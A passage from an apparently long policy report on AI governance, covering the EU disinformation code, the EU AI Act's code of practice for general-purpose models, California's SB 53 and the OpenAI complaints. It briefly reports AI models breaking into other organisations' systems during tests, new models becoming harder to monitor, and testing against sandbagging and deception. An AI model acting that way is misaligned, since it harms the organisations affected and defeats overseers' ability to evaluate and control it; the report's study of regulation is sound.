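In 2018 the European Commission asked the large online platforms to write a code against disinformation. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed it that October, along with advertising associations, and Microsoft and TikTok joined later. Their commitments included labelling political advertisements, closing fake accounts and helping researchers. Before the October signing, a panel of media organisations, academics and fact-checkers had objected that the text contained no measurable objectives and no way to enforce it.

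Later reviews supported the panel's view. The companies reported on their own performance, and in 2020 a group of national media regulators found the reports too general to check, with too little information about individual countries. In its own review that year, the Commission called the companies' efforts incomplete and inconsistent. In 2021 the European Court of Auditors concluded that the code had failed to hold the platforms accountable.

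A stronger version followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. The largest platforms agreed to report every six months on a common template, with figures for each country. In early 2023 the Commission complained that Twitter's first report under the new code contained hardly any data. Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought a few months earlier, left the code that May.

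The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to elections, and lets the Commission fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover. In February 2025 the Commission accepted the disinformation code as an official code of conduct under the Act, with effect from July. Companies can still refuse to sign, but following the code gives a platform a recognised way to show that it is dealing with disinformation. The yearly independent audit that the Act requires must also cover the platform's commitments under the code.

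This gave the platforms a reason to promise less. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checking into its search results or YouTube, and it withdrew from the code's fact-checking commitments. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit in Berlin, calculated that the largest platforms had dropped nearly a third of the measures they had accepted in 2022. Dropping so many measures just before auditors were due to check them raises some doubt about the platforms' motives. The companies would probably say that they cut only what did not suit their services, and that may be true of some measures.

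Better templates did not solve the reporting problem either. In June 2025 the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, published a review of efforts by Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok in the first half of 2024. It found them limited and inconsistent. A platform can report how many labels it attached to posts, for example, without showing whether fewer people were misled. Disinformation has no measure comparable to pounds of arsenic, so even an honest signatory would struggle to prove that the code worked.

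Twitter, now called X, was still bound by the Act after it left the code. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million for its misleading blue ticks, its poor archive of advertisements and its failure to give researchers access to data. The 2018 code also included commitments to be open about advertising and to help researchers, but no one could fine a company for ignoring them.

### Do AI developers meet the conditions?

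Andrew King, who co-wrote the emissions study, later listed the common features of successful codes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* as pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial checks on whether members comply, and a forum where members can revise the rules. INPO's history suggests further conditions: a small group of operators, a shared risk, and a financial reward for doing well.

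AI developers face only some of this outside pressure. The European Commission can fine companies that supply general-purpose models, and the European AI code is backed by law, as the disinformation code now is. Some American states can penalise developers for breaking transparency rules. But the United States has no agency that licenses frontier models, so a developer that ignored its peers would not face an order like the one that closed the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

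The AI industry is further from having impartial checks. INPO's teams spend two weeks inside a nuclear plant, with far more access than most outside evaluators of AI models have had. The closest AI developers have come to peer inspection was in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, but neither examined how the other made its decisions. Auditors who only confirm that a developer follows its own safety framework may have as little effect as the certifiers of chemical companies have had.

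The small number of leading AI developers is more promising, since their chief executives could meet in one room as easily as those of the nuclear companies. They can already discuss common rules through the Frontier Model Forum, but it doesn't inspect or grade its members, and important developers, including the Chinese ones, don't belong to it. The National Commission also warned that any oil industry version of INPO must be separate from the industry's lobbying group, which had a record of opposing stricter safety rules. AI developers would likewise need to keep inspection separate from lobbying.

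Competition is a much bigger obstacle. Nuclear operators could lose little by sharing what they learned, but AI developers are competing for the same customers and staff, and Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for dropping its promise to pause. AI developers also guard their methods closely. The National Commission expected trade secrets to cause problems in the oil industry, where technology varies and changes more than in nuclear power. AI changes faster than either. Competition law can also be an obstacle. King and Lenox note that it often limits how far an industry can punish its own members, and an agreement between rivals to delay new models could raise similar legal concerns.

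How much one AI company's failure affects the others depends on the kind of harm. A catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably bring strict rules for all of them, which their leaders have good reason to fear. But people know which chatbot they used, whereas they did not distinguish between chemical companies. When a product harms someone, the victims sue its maker, and a rival may gain customers. No law makes other developers help pay the damages, as the Price-Anderson Act does for reactor operators. A legislature could pass such a law, which would give each company a direct interest in how carefully the others behave.

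Safety is also less reliably profitable in AI than in nuclear power. A well-run reactor spends more time generating electricity, so its precautions partly pay for themselves. Careful testing may win an AI developer some business customers, but it also delays a product that competitors are racing to match. Insurers could change this by putting pressure on developers, but they would need grades as trustworthy as INPO's to set their prices.

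Finally, somebody has to be able to tell whether a code is working. King and Lenox could do so because a law required thousands of factories to report the same chemicals in the same way, and they thought such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI developers do not yet publish any comparable record of the harm their products do, so researchers would have almost no data to test whether the signatories of an AI code cause less harm than other companies.

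## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI and the law behind it

The European Union has given its AI code the legal backing that the chemical industry's Responsible Care lacked. The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, puts binding duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many tasks and that other companies build products on. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that sets out one accepted way to meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

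### What the AI Act requires

Under the Act, a model's provider is the company that puts it on the European market, usually the developer. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists three main duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must document the model and share the information with the authorities and with companies that build on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a reasonably detailed summary of the training content.

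The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk". Roughly, this is a risk that comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause widespread harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Providers of these models must notify the Commission, test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

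The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The experts who drafted the code's safety chapter assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have such models. But they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, according to the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, since a small regulator cannot examine so many models closely.

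The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Providers of models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Providers owe these duties to a regulator, and the Act gives injured people no right to compensation. A breach might still help injured people in court if judges treat these duties as safety rules under the new Product Liability Directive, because judges would then presume that the product was defective. No court has yet decided whether to treat them that way.

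### The code's three chapters

The Act requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but does not specify how. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* points out that this could leave companies unsure whether they were complying and regulators unsure what to demand. The code explains how in three chapters.

The transparency chapter provides a standard form on which a company records a model's design, its intended uses, the sources of its training data, and the computing power and energy used. The company must keep the form up to date, store it for at least ten years and, on request, show it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also give businesses that build on the model the information they need within 14 days. This should let those businesses see at least one step further along the supply chain, extending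 what Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon. The code encourages companies to publish the information but does not require it.

The copyright chapter mainly concerns the software that collects training data from the web. This software must not get around paywalls and must follow robots.txt, a file that website owners use to keep it out. Companies must also take steps to stop their models from reproducing protected work, and give copyright holders a way to complain. A company that does all this can still lose a copyright lawsuit, because the chapter covers only the Act's duty to have a copyright policy.

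The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

### From risk identification to the model report

Suppose a company is preparing to release a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), it first needs a safety framework. Several companies had already published one after the Seoul summit, but the code specifies more of the contents. The company must define tiers of risk, describe the protections required at each tier, and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached. It must finish the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five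 business days of approving it.

#### Identifying and testing the risks

The company then identifies the model's systemic risks. Every signatory must assess four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions

The company must also look for other systemic risks, drawing on a longer list of examples that includes public mental health, discrimination and privacy. The harms alleged in *Garcia* and *Mobley* therefore appear in the code, but a company could conclude that emotional dependence on its chatbot is not a systemic risk and do nothing more about it. It would have a reasonable argument, because the Act's definition covers only risks specific to the most advanced models, and people can become dependent on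 fairly simple chatbots.

For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. In this example, the testers would have to guard against sandbagging and give the model at least the tools and skilled prompting that a real attacker could supply. The code gives 20 business days as adequate for most tests, compared with the one week that OpenAI reportedly allowed for GPT-4o in 2024.

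Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The company can skip this if the model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe. It can also do without them if it searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second exception is understandable while there are so few qualified evaluators, but it gives companies little reason to help create more.

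#### Deciding whether to go ahead

Next the company compares the results with its risk tiers, leaving a safety margin for abilities its tests may have missed and protections that may fail. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as adding protections, restricting access or withholding the model, and then reassess the risks.

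Anthropic has signed the code, which commits it to not proceeding with a model whose risks it considers unacceptable. This is close to the promise to pause that Anthropic removed from its own policy in February 2026, and the code makes no exception for a company whose competitors are about to release something similar. However, the company still sets the tiers and the margin, and decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable.

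The protections might include filtering the model's answers or releasing the model first to vetted users. The company must also protect the model from theft by insiders and outside criminals. The code describes the outsiders as a team of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. This is a demanding standard for an ordinary business, but many foreign governments could spend much more. The code asks companies to consider other likely attackers but does not name governments.

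#### Reporting to the AI Office

By the time it releases the model, the company must normally give the AI Office a model report. The report has to explain:

- why the company considers the risks acceptable, and what would change its mind
- how it made the decision to proceed, and whether outside evaluators influenced it
- the results of every relevant test, with at least five randomly chosen samples of what the model was asked and how it responded
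- which protections are in place, and their limits
- how it intends to develop the model over the next six months

The company must attach any available reports from the outside evaluators, and may redact the model report only where national security law requires it. The random samples make it harder for the company to show the AI Office only flattering results, and the office can ask for more samples. The company must update the model report if its reasons for calling the risks acceptable no longer hold, and usually every six months for its most capable models.

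A developer can release the model without the AI Office's approval, so if the office finds the report unconvincing, the public may already be using the model. By contrast, a nuclear reactor cannot operate until the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses it.

The company keeps monitoring the model after release and must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe, the company must also give a suitable number of independent researchers free access to it, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. It must not retaliate against researchers who follow basic rules, and it generally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These terms address the two main problems that Birhane and colleagues found among auditors without a contract.

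The code also covers responsibility for risks within the company. A signatory meets this part if a board committee oversees the risks, an internal audit team checks how staff manage them, and the executive who monitors them does not also run research or products. Anthropic did not separate those executive roles in 2025, but the code accepts other suitable arrangements. Cruise might have benefited from the structure the code describes.

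The public sees much less than the regulator. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

### What signing changes

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains what happens to a company that does not use the code.

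| | Signs and follows the code | Stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under the AI Act | The same | The same |
| How it shows compliance | By following the code | By other adequate means, which it must report and explain |
| What the AI Office concentrates on | Whether the company follows the code | Whether the company's own measures satisfy the Act |
| Requests for information and access to models | Usually fewer | Possibly more |
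| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same |

A company that does not sign the code can show that it complies with the law by comparing its own measures with the code's and explaining the differences. The code is therefore likely to become the benchmark even for companies that reject it. The OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) accurately calls it a "co-regulatory instrument".

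Signing the code does not guarantee that a company complies with the Act, and the code states that even following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission would find it awkward to punish a company that had followed a code it approved, but it has kept the right to do so.

A signatory can withdraw at any time, as Twitter did from the disinformation code. The AI Office will review the AI code at least every two years, and companies must decide again whether to sign each new version. Revisions let the code keep up with the technology, but a stricter version could lose signatories.

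### Who signed and who refused

Euronews (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that the first 26 signatories included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Anthropic also signed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted 27 companies in December 2025, but by September 2026 the Commission's list of full signatories had shrunk to 21, with eight names no longer on it and two new ones. None of the eight was a leading model developer, and the Commission's page does not explain their absence.

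Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright provisions "an over-reach", according to Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*. The company must show in some other way that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

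Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). He has a point about scope, because the Act does not mention details such as 20 days of testing or five random samples. But a duty to assess risks has little effect until somebody decides what counts as an adequate assessment. Refusing to sign also leaves Meta with more uncertainty, since it has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough.

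The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either, but they have the same duties as other developers for any general-purpose model they put on the European market.

### How the code was drafted

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the code, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and gave them about nine months. They worked in four groups and revised the text after comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. The Commission was supposed to publish the code on 2 May 2025, three months before the duties began, but published it on 10 July (Jackson, 2025, *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*). Companies then had just over three weeks to study the final version.

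The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mentions separate workshops for model providers, alongside an online survey and working group meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, objected that these workshops gave the companies privileged access to the drafters. Groups representing authors, musicians and publishers later complained that the final text did not protect their members' work.

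Industry was unhappy too, and not only Meta. In July 2025, dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to postpone parts of the Act for two years, though Mistral still signed the code.

The drafters needed to talk to the companies, which know most about how their models work and whose signatures the code depends on. But private workshops let a company call a measure impractical without an outside expert there to disagree. The provisions most convenient for companies, such as the exception for those that cannot find an outside evaluator, may result from lobbying or may only reflect how few evaluators there are, and the final text doesn't show which. The safety chapter's drafters admitted to "difficult trade-offs", though they considered the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

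### Do the companies' documents meet the code?

Researchers have compared companies' documents with the code but have not established whether the companies comply. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* matched the safety measures in a draft of the code with passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies. It helps readers find precedents for each measure, but it expressly does not assess legal compliance, and a matching passage may describe a practice that falls well short of what the code requires.

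The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' documents with the code's requirement to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. The comparison can show which methods a company reported, but outsiders still have to trust that the company used them well.

The strongest evidence of a gap comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which concluded that the companies' safety frameworks "have weak teeth". Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller versions as legal deadlines approached, but the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The code calls for measurable risk tiers, independent evaluators and defined responsibilities, so the frameworks seem to fall short in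 areas it covers. These weaknesses are not necessarily breaches, because a tier can be measurable without being a single number, and Meta has not signed the code.

The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but Stelling and colleagues reached a similar view of 12 earlier frameworks. Both assessments relied on published documents. The AI Office receives the unredacted frameworks and model reports, so it is much better placed to decide whether the companies comply.

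The evidence is clearer on the Act's own requirement that developers publish a summary of their training data. Many had published only a cursory summary, or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Anyone can check for a published summary without the expertise and access needed to judge a safety margin.

### The AI Office's powers

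The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three that the AI Office can use in turn:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. If these are not enough, or if the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The company has to provide access, which can include source code.
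3. It can require a company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. If a provider offers to fix a problem, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. This could let a regulator enforce the kind of voluntary promise that AI companies made to the White House.

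In 2026 the EU postponed another part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" AI systems such as hiring software. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that those rules now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates. The amendments did not delay the duties on general-purpose models or the start of their enforcement, so developers of large language models already have to answer to the AI Office.

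### The first requests for information

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler describes the Office's approach until then as very cooperative.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the AI Office's requests to developers of the most advanced models covered how they protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators and what they did with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with the copyright rules. Virkkunen did not name the recipients. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and the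 company risks a fine if it ignores that too.

By September the Commission was speaking more sharply, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it was high time for the providers "to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

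In October the AI Office sent both companies requests about these incidents. It had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

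The Commission is still working out the procedure for fines. In October, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) described draft rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years. The restarts would make it harder for a company to escape a fine by drawing out an investigation.

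### Dialogue or firmer action

The AI Office prefers to start by talking to companies. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with them "a first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases in which discussion is not enough. Virkkunen said that some providers did not receive the August requests because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

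This approach has advantages. Engineers may be more open about a weakness if admitting it does not immediately start a legal case, and the AI Office can get a fault fixed faster by asking than by litigating. The office also has few specialists. The drafters of the safety chapter wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people, and Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030.

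But the discussions are private, so outsiders cannot tell what the AI Office asked for or whether it got it. A regulator that depends on a company's cooperation may also become reluctant to upset it. Christoph argues that the AI Office should use its powers early, because what happens in the first few months will determine how seriously companies take the code. After the breach at Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, also called for a more active AI Office.

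In November, Pour Demain and two other organisations went further in an open letter to EU leaders, urging the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what companies report, such as their test results and how much computing power they use. This seems the more important demand, because the code relies heavily on companies' own assessments. If the AI Office cannot check a model report, it will have trouble proving the report wrong.

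Enforcement of the Digital Services Act suggests how long this could take. The Commission opened a case against X within months of that law's risk rules taking effect in August 2023 but did not fine the company until December 2025. It also had more staff for that work and years of experience with competition cases.

The Commission may soon open its first formal cases under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Bloomberg reported that it was preparing investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could begin in December 2026 or January 2027 (described in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies. Both companies have signed the code, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that were still in testing (Constantin,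 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

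## California's SB 53 and company-written safety rules

Outside experts wrote the European code, but California lets the largest developers write their own safety rules and then holds them to those rules. The law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect in January 2026 and was the first of its kind in the United States.

### What the law requires

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

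SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Catastrophic risks include only disasters in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. This definition excludes the harms alleged in *Garcia* and *Mobley*.

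The framework must describe, among other things, the company's thresholds for dangerous abilities, the protections it applies, its use of outside evaluators and its security for unreleased model weights. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) notes that the law "does not prescribe any particular standards". A company only has to explain whether and how it does these things.

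Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outsiders will test every model that has advanced hacking skills. Releasing such a model without those tests would break the law. If the developer promises only to "consider" outside tests, the state has almost nothing to enforce. The developer can also rewrite the framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

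Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. Smaller frontier developers need to give only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large ones must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and security details if they describe what kind of material they removed and why.

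These reports cover only models that the company releases, though its staff may be using a more dangerous one. Large developers must therefore send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are not public and are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, a category so narrow that the Hugging Face breach fell outside it.

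A large developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Only the attorney general can sue for a breach, and the penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. The law does not define a single violation, so a court would have to decide whether releasing one model without a promised safeguard counts as one violation or many. The penalty applies only to large developers, for whom $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, so a public finding that a company broke its promises would probably hurt it more than the fine.

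### How SB 53 differs from SB 1047

California's legislature had passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September after OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed it. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue over $500 million |
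| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | Allowed, subject to the company's own framework |
| Outside checks | A third-party auditor every year | The company discloses whether it used outside evaluators |
| Emergency shutdown | The developer had to be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Oversight | A new state board | The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services |
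| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047's penalties would have applied when a model caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, a first offence could have cost the developer $10 million.

In his veto message, Newsom said that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The objection is reasonable, but it applies at least as strongly to SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test. He more likely changed his mind because SB 53 demands much less.

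Newsom had appointed a group of experts to propose an alternative, and Wiener based SB 53 on their June 2025 report. Legislators then narrowed the bill further by dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic supported the bill, but OpenAI supported it only after Newsom had signed it.

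Newsom said the law "does a little, not enough". Wiener now says Newsom should have signed the original bill, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, defends the lighter law. It considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing technical requirements into a statute but a weaker one against audits, since an auditor can check whether a company followed its framework even if the framework changes often.

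### The Midas Project's complaint

SB 53 faced its first public test within weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards for models with high cyber risk, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore state law.

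OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. On its reading, a model needs the safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him. Encode sponsored SB 53 and wants it to have some effect, but OpenAI has a stronger interest in its own reading of the text, which it published only when it needed one.

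Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company still had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It conceded that it had no definitive test for this and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. This is a reason for doubt, though leading a benchmark does not prove that a model had reached the level of autonomy the framework's drafters had in mind.

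The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No official finding has emerged on the complaint or on whose reading is correct.

In September 2026 the Midas Project further alleged that OpenAI had released the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a risk tier for any of them, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. In its Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May to meet its legal duties, OpenAI had promised to give each new model a tier from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

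OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under the older Preparedness Framework, and said the new document explained how its practices fit particular regulations. But the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires it to publish a summary of the results of any catastrophic-risk assessment under the framework. The allegation is weakest on harmful manipulation, which the law does not count as a catastrophic risk.

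### Can a company's own rules bind it?

In principle they can, because SB 53 leaves the final interpretation to a court, not the company. OpenAI's sincere belief in its reading might also protect it less than it seems, because the good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not the separate duty to follow the framework. A company that honestly misread its own rules could still owe a penalty.

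A judge would have to decide how to interpret unclear wording in a framework. American courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and the same approach would suit a framework, since the company could have written it more clearly. But a framework is not a contract, and a judge may hesitate to penalise a company for breaking a rule whose meaning was uncertain.

The complaints also show how much a company gains from controlling the text of its own safety rules. OpenAI could clarify a safeguard on the day it released the model that might have needed it, and could publish two frameworks but assess its models under only one. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

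Companies have a reason to promise less when their safety rules are legally enforceable. The attorney general can prove a violation more easily if the rules set a precise threshold, since a vague one leaves the company's lawyers room to argue. The large platforms cut their commitments under the EU's disinformation code shortly before auditors were due to check them. SB 53 had been in effect for less than two months when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but the company gave competition as its main reason, and a fine of $1 million is unlikely to have influenced a decision worth billions.

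OpenAI's new framework is evidence in the other direction. Its numbered tiers are quite specific, so the Midas Project could notice that they were missing. The four categories are the same four risks that every signatory of the European code must assess, so European rules probably explain the extra detail better than California's do. Companies may write clearer promises when somebody else decides what the document must contain.

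### Who checks

The Midas Project could compare only what OpenAI had published. SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, as ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out. The state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November 2026 study by Scott Singer and 12 others from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives a more favourable account. It describes a system in which companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies verify their claims. The evidence should help legislators avoid both premature rules and dangerous delay. California still has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incoming incident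 reports.

The study accepts that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents, and it warns that the state must prepare for AI systems that can fully automate AI research. Its writers know the law well, but some have a stake in it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the expert group behind SB 53 and now works at Anthropic, and another contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services.

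"Trust but verify" is a sensible design, but so far SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. Companies write their own confidential summaries and send them to the Office of Emergency Services, and the law does not give the office inspectors to test them.

The attorney general can use other powers. In September 2026 he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). When he sued the company in November, the caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Yet in the complaint he accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 was supposed to punish. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively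 with his office and that every major AI lab faced the same problem (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. All three states require safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, identifies some important differences.

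New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. California generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A shorter deadline gives officials a better chance of limiting the damage, but companies may have to report before they know what happened. California lets companies amend their reports, which would make a shorter deadline there more workable. New York's act, unlike California's, does not protect whistleblowers.

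Illinois differs most in requiring outside evaluation. Early versions of the California and New York laws also required it, but legislators removed the requirement from both, in New York after fierce opposition. Developers in those two states need only disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

The Illinois rule could have effects well beyond Illinois. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, because having different practices for each state would be awkward. Outsiders who evaluate a model for Illinois will usually be testing the same model people use in California.

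### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

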